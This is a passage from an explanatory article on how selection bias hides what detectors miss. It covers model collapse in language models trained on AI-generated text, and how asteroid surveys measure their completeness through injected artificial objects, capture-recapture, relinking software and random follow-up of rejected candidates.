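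In the bell curve example, this could keep the variance stable or make it grow, depending on how many central values are left out. Suppose a preference for typical samples multiplies the variance by 0.9 in each generation. If training the next model leaves out the 10% of values closest to the centre, the variance of the rest is 1.11 times as large, and the curve keeps its width because 0.9 × 1.11 is almost exactly 1. If training leaves out the closest 20%, the variance is multiplied by 0.9 × 1.24, or about 1.12, in each generation and grows nearly tenfold in 20 generations. Shabgahi and colleagues saw the same sensitivity in their own simulation, where a threshold of 0.85 delayed collapse but the variance could grow out of control at 0.80.

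They then tested the method on small language models over six stages. At each stage, the latest model regenerated the whole previous dataset, and the team added a new portion of human text, so the human share fell from 100% to about a sixth. Models trained with the truncated penalty could be trained on over 2.3 times as much synthetic data before they began to collapse. *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs* (Parker, 2026) describes a study in *npj Artificial Intelligence* with the same method and figure, so that study is almost certainly this one.

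The setup is harsher than accumulation because the old human text doesn't stay in the dataset. By the sixth stage, the oldest portion had been rewritten five times. Even so, random errors alone shouldn't cause a collapse. In the brightness example, this scheme would reduce the squared error to 0.58 times its first-generation value by the sixth stage, because new measurements keep arriving. The decline in the language models therefore probably comes mostly from systematic errors, such as favouring likely wording. The truncated penalty is meant to counteract these errors.

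Shabgahi and colleagues also measured what the models forgot. For each paragraph of training text, they generated five questions, each with a true and a false continuation, and counted how often the model gave the true one a higher probability. After six stages on Wikipedia text, a model with 1 billion parameters scored higher with the truncated penalty than with the normal one. This test measures knowledge of facts more directly than perplexity does, but it does not distinguish common facts from rare ones.

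### Rising scores and rare knowledge

The general ability of new models has not declined, although some early warnings about model collapse implied that AI text on the web would make each new model worse than the last. On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 162 and the later GPT-6 Astra scored 166, according to Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, which evaluates AI models, report rapid gains in the skills needed for AI research. They add that these skills are getting harder to measure.

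These gains are strong evidence against the forecast in its general form. But developers have also improved their training methods and used more computing power, so AI text on the web could still have slowed progress. A developer could test this by training the same model on equal amounts of web text from before and after ChatGPT's release, with the same filters.

The index scores also don't show whether models are losing rare knowledge or variety. Song and colleagues' experiment gives some reason for concern. Qwen2.5-Coder initially solved 23.8% of the competition programming problems in LiveCodeBench. After five rounds it solved almost none with any of the filters, although it kept between 12% and 33% of its HumanEval+ score.

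That may reflect difficulty more than rarity. Suppose the chance of getting one step right falls from 90% to 60%. The success rate on one-step problems falls by a third, but on five-step problems it falls from 59% to 8%. The model would stop solving harder problems first even if it lost common and rare techniques at the same rate.

Writing on the web has become more uniform in some respects. Among pages published since ChatGPT's release, Bestvater and colleagues found that em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026. The use of 27 words and phrases typical of AI, such as "delve" and "tapestry", more than doubled over the same period, though nearly all of that increase came before mid-2024. A model trained on these pages will learn the new frequencies. But the counts measure only average style, and a page written in this style can still contain a fact that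 appears nowhere else.

A direct test would be to ask successive models the same questions about facts that appeared on only a few web pages before 2022, and compare the results with those for well-known facts. The models would need to be similar in size, because a larger one may retain more rare facts even if its training data contain fewer of them.

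## How to find what a detector misses

Asking a language model about rare facts works as a test because people can check its answers against the original web pages. An asteroid survey also needs answers from outside its own detector. Astronomers can get them by inserting artificial asteroids at known positions in the images, searching the same sky in a different way, or following up candidates that the detector rejected.

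### Counting artificial asteroids

Suppose a survey inserts 1,000 artificial asteroids of a certain brightness into its images and its software finds 200. Completeness at that brightness is 20%, so if the software also finds 30 real asteroids, there were probably about 150. Surveys repeat this for each range of brightness and, ideally, speed, because one overall figure would hide the blind spots.

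Heinze (2021), in *NEO Population, Velocity Bias, and Impact Risk from an ATLAS Analysis*, describes an unusually thorough injection test. The ATLAS team used 15 months of real images from 2017 and 2018:

1. They created 42.2 billion artificial near-Earth objects, far more than really exist, with orbits based on an existing population model.
2. They kept the 6.58 million that came close enough or became bright enough for ATLAS to have some chance of detecting them.
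3. They painted these into the images with the right position, brightness and trail length.
4. They ran the normal ATLAS software, which generally requires four detections in one night, or three for fast objects that leave trails.
5. For each range of size, they divided the number found by the number created. They then divided the count of real detections by that fraction.

Clouds, moonlight and camera faults affected the artificial asteroids just as they affected the real ones. These are five of the narrow size ranges:

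| Approximate diameter | Real objects detected | Share of artificial objects found | Estimated real number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 m | 24 | 1 in 30 | 720 |
| 140 m | 8 | 1 in 240 | 1,900 |
| 34 m | 6 | 1 in 17,000 | 99,000 |
| 14 m | 1 | 1 in 840,000 | 840,000 |
| 10 m | 0 | 1 in 3.4 million | 0 |

The shares are tiny because most small asteroids never came near the Earth during those 15 months. Adding up all the ranges gives about 372,000 near-Earth objects larger than 34 metres and 16 million larger than 10 metres.

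The zero in the last row can't be right, since the next smaller range had two detections and an estimate of over 10 million. When the expected number of detections is three, a survey will still find none about 5% of the time by chance. At a detection rate of 1 in 3.4 million, zero detections are therefore compatible with anything up to about 10 million asteroids. If the software had found no artificial asteroids either, the test would still have revealed a blind spot, but the calculation would be zero divided by zero, so we couldn't estimate how many real asteroids were in it.

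Most of the known errors make the estimates too low. Real asteroids vary in brightness as they rotate, but the artificial ones did not, so a real one is more likely to fade below the limit in one of its four images. Another 13 candidates were probably real, but nobody observed them for long enough to establish their orbits, so their sizes are unknown and the team couldn't count them. If all 13 had been about 10 metres across, the estimate for objects larger than 10 metres would rise from 16 million to 56 million. Heinze considers that extreme case implausible, but it shows how much a few lost candidates can change an estimate where completeness is low.

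### Fast asteroids

The artificial asteroids also revealed a strong bias against small objects that pass the Earth at high speed. To check whether other surveys share this bias, the team looked at worldwide discoveries from January 2016 to August 2019. They selected 1,259 near-Earth objects, roughly 20 to 90 metres across, that astronomers discovered as they passed within about 20 times the Moon's distance from Earth.

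According to the population model, half of such passes should be faster than 17.5 kilometres per second and a quarter faster than 23.9. Surveys had discovered 1,128 objects in the slower half, so they should have found about as many in the faster half. They had found only 131, of which 25 were in the fastest quarter. Surveys had therefore missed 88% of the expected number in the faster half and 96% in the fastest quarter.

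These percentages take the slow discoveries as the standard, but surveys miss most small slow asteroids too. If they found one slow asteroid in ten, they would find only about one in 86 of the faster half. The percentages also assume that small near-Earth objects have the same mix of orbits as large ones. Heinze thinks this is reasonable but can't test it, because only four of the 713 real objects that ATLAS detected were small, close and faster than the median. The true number of small asteroids in high-speed orbits could differ from the model by a factor of a few without anyone noticing.

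Much of the bias arises because a fast asteroid spreads its light along a trail. At 100 degrees a day, the trail in a 30-second exposure is 125 arcseconds long, and each 2-arcsecond piece of it has about a sixtieth of the light. But when the team allowed for this, surveys still missed more fast asteroids than slow ones. Fast asteroids are also near the Earth for less time, their paths across the sky can bend too much for the linking software, and observers have to follow them up sooner. A faster asteroid also does more damage if it hits than a slower one of the same size.

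### Artificial asteroids that don't resemble real ones

An injection test measures how well software finds the objects that people chose to insert. Lee, Paek and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Point Source Injection Strategies on KMTNet Real/Bogus Classification*, show how much the placement of those objects can matter. They used images from a Korean network of three telescopes to train classifiers that separate real objects from image faults. Every example of a real object in the training data was an artificial point of light, and the team varied only where they put these points.

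One set had points at random positions. Another had points near galaxies, where exploding stars usually appear, and a third combined half of each. The team trained ten classifiers on each set and tested them on real observations:

| Real test images | Random positions | Near galaxies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 clear images of asteroids: share found | 97% | 45% | 98% |
| 97 doubtful images of asteroids: share found | 64% | 0.6% | 54% |
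| 10 images of exploding stars and similar events: share found | 50% | 85% | 99% |
| 44,427 false detections: share rejected | 93% | 76% | 76% |

The classifiers trained near galaxies had learned to treat a galaxy as a sign that the point beside it was real. Asteroids can appear anywhere, so most of them had no galaxy beside them. A lower threshold wouldn't have helped much, because the AUC over all the test images was 0.53, barely better than chance.

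All the classifiers had done well on artificial points held back from their own training sets. A team that ran only this test would have thought the near-galaxy classifiers worked. Injection tests therefore need a comparison with real objects, such as known asteroids whose orbits show where they should appear.

The Rubin Observatory tested its software by inserting artificial points into images of one field. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) reports that the software found more than 95% of the points at least six times brighter than the noise, and half of those about five times brighter. In images of the star cluster 47 Tucanae, crowding was so extreme that the software often skipped the step that separates overlapping stars, which left large gaps in the catalogue. Asteroid searches use subtracted images and avoid that step, so they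 may do better in crowded places. Inserting the same points into the 47 Tucanae images would show whether they do, and by how much.

### Comparing two searches

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, releasing them and catching a second sample. The share of marked fish in the second catch indicates what fraction of the lake's fish they caught the first time. The method, called capture-recapture, also works for two asteroid searches of the same sky and needs no artificial objects.

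Suppose there are *N* asteroids. One search finds *n*₁ of them, the other finds *n*₂, and *m* asteroids appear in both lists. If the searches are independent, the second finds the same share of the first search's asteroids as it does of all asteroids:

*m*/*n*₁ = *n*₂/*N*, so *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂/*m*.

With finds of 800 and 500 and an overlap of 400, the estimate is 1,000 asteroids. With an overlap of 450, it is only 889. If there are really 1,000 asteroids, the estimate of how many are still missing moves in the wrong direction as the overlap grows:

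| Overlap | Different asteroids found | Estimated total | Estimated number missing | True number missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 950 | 1,143 | 193 | 50 |
| 400 | 900 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |
| 450 | 850 | 889 | 39 | 150 |

An overlap of 450 can easily arise if both searches are worse at finding faint asteroids. Say that 500 of the 1,000 are bright and 500 are faint. The first search finds all the bright ones and 60% of the faint ones, or 800 in total. The second finds 75% of the bright ones and 25% of the faint ones, or 500 in total. On average, both searches find 375 of the same bright asteroids and 75 of the same faint ones.

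Applying the formula separately to each group corrects the error. For bright asteroids it gives 500 × 375/375 = 500, and for faint ones 300 × 125/75 = 500. But this requires knowing which property causes the error. If 100 of the 1,000 asteroids are invisible to both searches, no grouping can recover them, and the estimate will include at most the other 900.

The less the searches have in common, the better the estimate. Two detectors trained on the same catalogue give a poor estimate, and so do two surveys that both avoid the Milky Way. According to Heinze's 2021 paper, ATLAS is a better match for those surveys because it doesn't avoid the Milky Way. NEO Surveyor, a planned infrared space telescope, should also be more independent than another optical survey, because it will detect asteroids by their heat instead of reflected sunlight. An asteroid with a dark surface can be faint in visible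 light but bright in infrared.

### An asteroid that one rule excluded

Running a different program on old images is a cheaper way to search again, and in 2023 it turned up a potentially hazardous asteroid in ATLAS data. In *New Algorithm Discovers ‘Potentially Hazardous’ Asteroid*, Heinze describes testing HelioLinC3D, a program written for the Rubin Observatory, on the ATLAS archive. For weeks, it found only near-Earth objects that astronomers already knew about. Then it found the asteroid now called 2022 SF289, which is about 180 metres across and can come closer to the Earth's orbit than the Moon is to the Earth.

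ATLAS detected the asteroid 2022 SF289 three times a night on four nights, beginning on 19 September 2022. These detections weren't enough because the survey required four in a single night, as NOIRLab's *Asteroid-Discovery Algorithm Created for Rubin Observatory Ensnares Its First ‘Potentially Hazardous’ Object* explains. After HelioLinC3D provided an orbit, astronomers also found the asteroid in images from three other surveys.

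The rule exists because two or three false detections can easily line up by chance. It misses the most real asteroids near the detection limit. Suppose the software has a 75% chance of detecting an asteroid in each image, independently. The chance of four detections in one night is 0.75⁴, or 32%, so the chance that the asteroid is still unreported after four nights is about 22%. If the chance per image is 50%, that rises to 77%.

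HelioLinC3D can work with fewer detections a night because it compares several nights. The original HelioLinC, introduced in *Finding Asteroids Down the Back of the Couch* (2018), guesses the two numbers that a tracklet doesn't provide: the object's distance and how fast that distance is changing. It then calculates where each tracklet's object would be at the same time. If the guess is about right, tracklets of the same asteroid from different nights end up close together, while false ones scatter.

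This blind spot came from a rule that people wrote, and HelioLinC3D isn't a learned model either. Heinze says in *Blinding the Watchman*, in Communications of the ACM, that it uses no deep learning or other artificial intelligence, "just very clever math". A rule like the one that caused this blind spot can still bias a detector that learns from the catalogue.

*Linking Sky-plane Observations of Moving Objects* (2023) questions whether taking four images a night is worthwhile. As an alternative, it suggests making each exposure four times as long and taking only two every other night. The total exposure time would be the same, and the survey could detect slow asteroids about half as bright as the faintest it detects now. But a fast asteroid would just leave a longer trail, so the change could worsen the existing speed bias.

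A similar search of old data from the Pan-STARRS1 telescope found nine objects that the survey's own software had missed. *A Well-Characterized Survey for Centaurs in Pan-STARRS1* (2024) concludes that the original software was still highly complete. It adds that the new search very likely found other real objects but discarded them along with the many false combinations.

The weeks without a new asteroid in the ATLAS data also suggest that the regular software is good at linking detected spots. They provide almost no evidence of how well it detects spots, because both programs worked from the same list and neither could find an asteroid whose spots weren't on it.

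HelioLinC3D also has limits. *From Data to Software to Science with the Rubin Observatory LSST* (2022) describes two kinds of object that Rubin's three-tracklet rule can exclude. Some near-Earth objects move too fast to form a tracklet, and very distant objects may hardly move between two images on the same night. The paper includes plans to search with THOR, another program, which can link single detections but needs much more computing power.

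According to *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* (2026), Rubin's documentation lists 324 guesses about distance and motion, with distances from 1.5 to 9.8 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. That range suits the main belt and includes near-Earth objects while they are farther out, but not asteroids during a close pass by the Earth.

### Following up the rejects

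The Minor Planet Center keeps the tracklets that nobody has linked to an object. Every year, more than a dozen of them turn out to show unknown near-Earth objects, despite digest2 scores that never reached 65, the threshold for posting. Vereš and colleagues report that the center announced 25 such discoveries in 2024. That is 0.7% of the near-Earth objects discovered that year, somewhat more than the 0.4% that never reached 65 in the simulation by Keys and colleagues.

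These 25 prove that the threshold excludes real near-Earth objects, but they don't show how many. Someone could link them only because telescopes happened to photograph them again. Objects that faded or moved away after one night remain unlinked in the file.

A random sample would give a better estimate. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveys report 100,000 unidentified tracklets below the threshold in a year, and 10,000 of them score between 30 and 65. The center could randomly pick 300 of these 10,000 and 300 of the other 90,000, and ask observers to follow all 600. If 6 of the first 300, or 2%, prove to be near-Earth objects, the estimate for the 10,000 is 200.

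If none of the second 300 is near-Earth, the best estimate for the lower group is zero. But the true share could still be as high as 1%, or 900 of the 90,000, by the same reasoning as for the empty row in the ATLAS table. Halving that limit would require following 600 candidates from the lower group. Random checks therefore work well for measuring a moderately common mistake, but measuring a rare one requires following many more candidates.

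The ordinary asteroids that the learned filter would have removed in 2024 show roughly how much telescope time extra candidates would take. Telescopes pointed at each one 14.7 times on average, and about half of those pointings were incidental. At the same rate, 600 extra candidates would take about 4,400 deliberate pointings, which is about two thirds of the telescope time that the learned filter would save. The extra candidates would also lengthen the yearly list by a tenth.

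The sample is useful only if observers follow up the candidates in it. They apparently ignored many low-scoring candidates when the center lowered the threshold in 2010, so the center might have to hide the scores of the randomly chosen ones. It should also record a failed follow-up as "unknown", because fast objects are the easiest to lose, and counting the lost ones as ordinary asteroids would put the original bias back into the sample.

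### Using the results in training

The weighting methods described above need *e*(*x*), the chance that the earlier detector labelled a real object of a given appearance. Injection tests and random follow-up can measure it. If the software finds 30% of the artificial faint asteroids in its images and observers confirm 80% of the real ones it finds, *e* is 0.24, and each confirmed faint asteroid should count as about 4.2. The 30% has to be a share of the asteroids that were in the images. The ATLAS table can't provide these weights because its shares also count asteroids that were never in the images.

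Where *e* is zero, the training set needs new examples instead. If a survey has no real ones, it can simulate them. Wang, Ge and Willis (2022) did this with images from the Zwicky Transient Facility in *Discovering Faint and High Apparent Motion Rate Near-Earth Asteroids*. Like Ye and colleagues, they worried that real streaks would bias a network towards bright asteroids, so they trained theirs only on simulated streaks, about 400,000 of them. They made most of these only a little brighter than the faintest streaks a person could see.

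On four nights of images from 2019, the network found six new asteroids and recovered nearly everything that earlier networks had found. The simulated streaks probably helped, but the program that picked out candidates for the network also accepted fainter pixels than Zwicky's software did, so some of the new asteroids might never have reached an earlier network.

The simulation also left out some kinds of streaks. To avoid satellites, Wang and colleagues simulated no streaks longer than 50 pixels, which corresponds to a speed of about 40 degrees a day. Heinze's analysis found that surveys detect fewer than 1% of small near-Earth objects moving faster than 50 degrees a day, so the network had no examples of the asteroids that surveys miss most. The team also kept streaks away from very bright stars, because the spikes of light around those stars caused false alarms. This greatly reduced false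 alarms but may have taught the network to ignore real asteroids near bright stars.

Rubin now routinely trains on artificial objects, and Zwicky routinely uses a mixture of real and simulated streaks. Acero-Cuellar and colleagues first trained Rubin's classifier on simulated images with added points of light, then continued with real images that also contained artificial points. In its test set, the classifier found 98.3% of the objects labelled as real, which included artificial ones. The researchers warn that this figure won't hold for comets or variable stars, because the inserted points don't represent them. It probably won't hold for asteroids fast enough to leave streaks either. *Interpretable Human-Label-Free Deep Learning for Real-Bogus Classification with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) describes another classifier that learns from inserted objects without human labels, using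 Rubin's software on images from the Subaru Telescope in Hawaii.

A detector trained on artificial positives still needs negatives. Lee and colleagues removed known asteroids, then labelled every detection they hadn't inserted as false. In a similar set that people checked by eye, 4.4% of the detections were real asteroids, variable stars or other changing objects. An earlier classifier had removed many false detections from that set, so the share of real objects in the training data was probably lower. A survey could avoid mislabelling real objects by labelling unchecked detections "unknown" and using only checked ones as negatives. It could also treat the unknown ones as undecided, as positive-unlabelled learning does.

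All of this depends on records of where each label came from. For every candidate, including the rejects, a survey would need to store:

- the version of the detector, its score and the threshold at the time
- whether a person, another program or a later orbit supplied the label
- why anyone followed the candidate up, for example because of a high score or a random draw
- whether the follow-up succeeded

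The ATLAS study shows why the reason for an observation matters. The team counted only real asteroids that the software had found without help, because the artificial ones got no help either. If someone had aimed the telescope at an asteroid because another survey had just discovered it, counting that asteroid would have made the population estimate too large. ATLAS rarely makes such observations, so the team had few to exclude. A survey that makes many could do the same analysis only if it had marked them.

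Orbits can also provide labels for detections the software didn't use. After Rubin's software discovered 93 asteroids in early test data, the team calculated where else those asteroids should appear and recovered another 143 detections. The software hadn't grouped these into tracklets because they were too few in one night or too far apart in time. Rubin's documentation describes similar searches for the main survey, but *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data* notes that the documentation doesn't specify whether these searches are running yet.

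A survey should keep some of these outside examples out of training. If it trains its next detector on every asteroid it recovers this way, it will have none left to test that detector on. New artificial asteroids can't fully replace the recovered ones if they come from the same simulator as the training examples, because they will also lack whatever the simulator leaves out.
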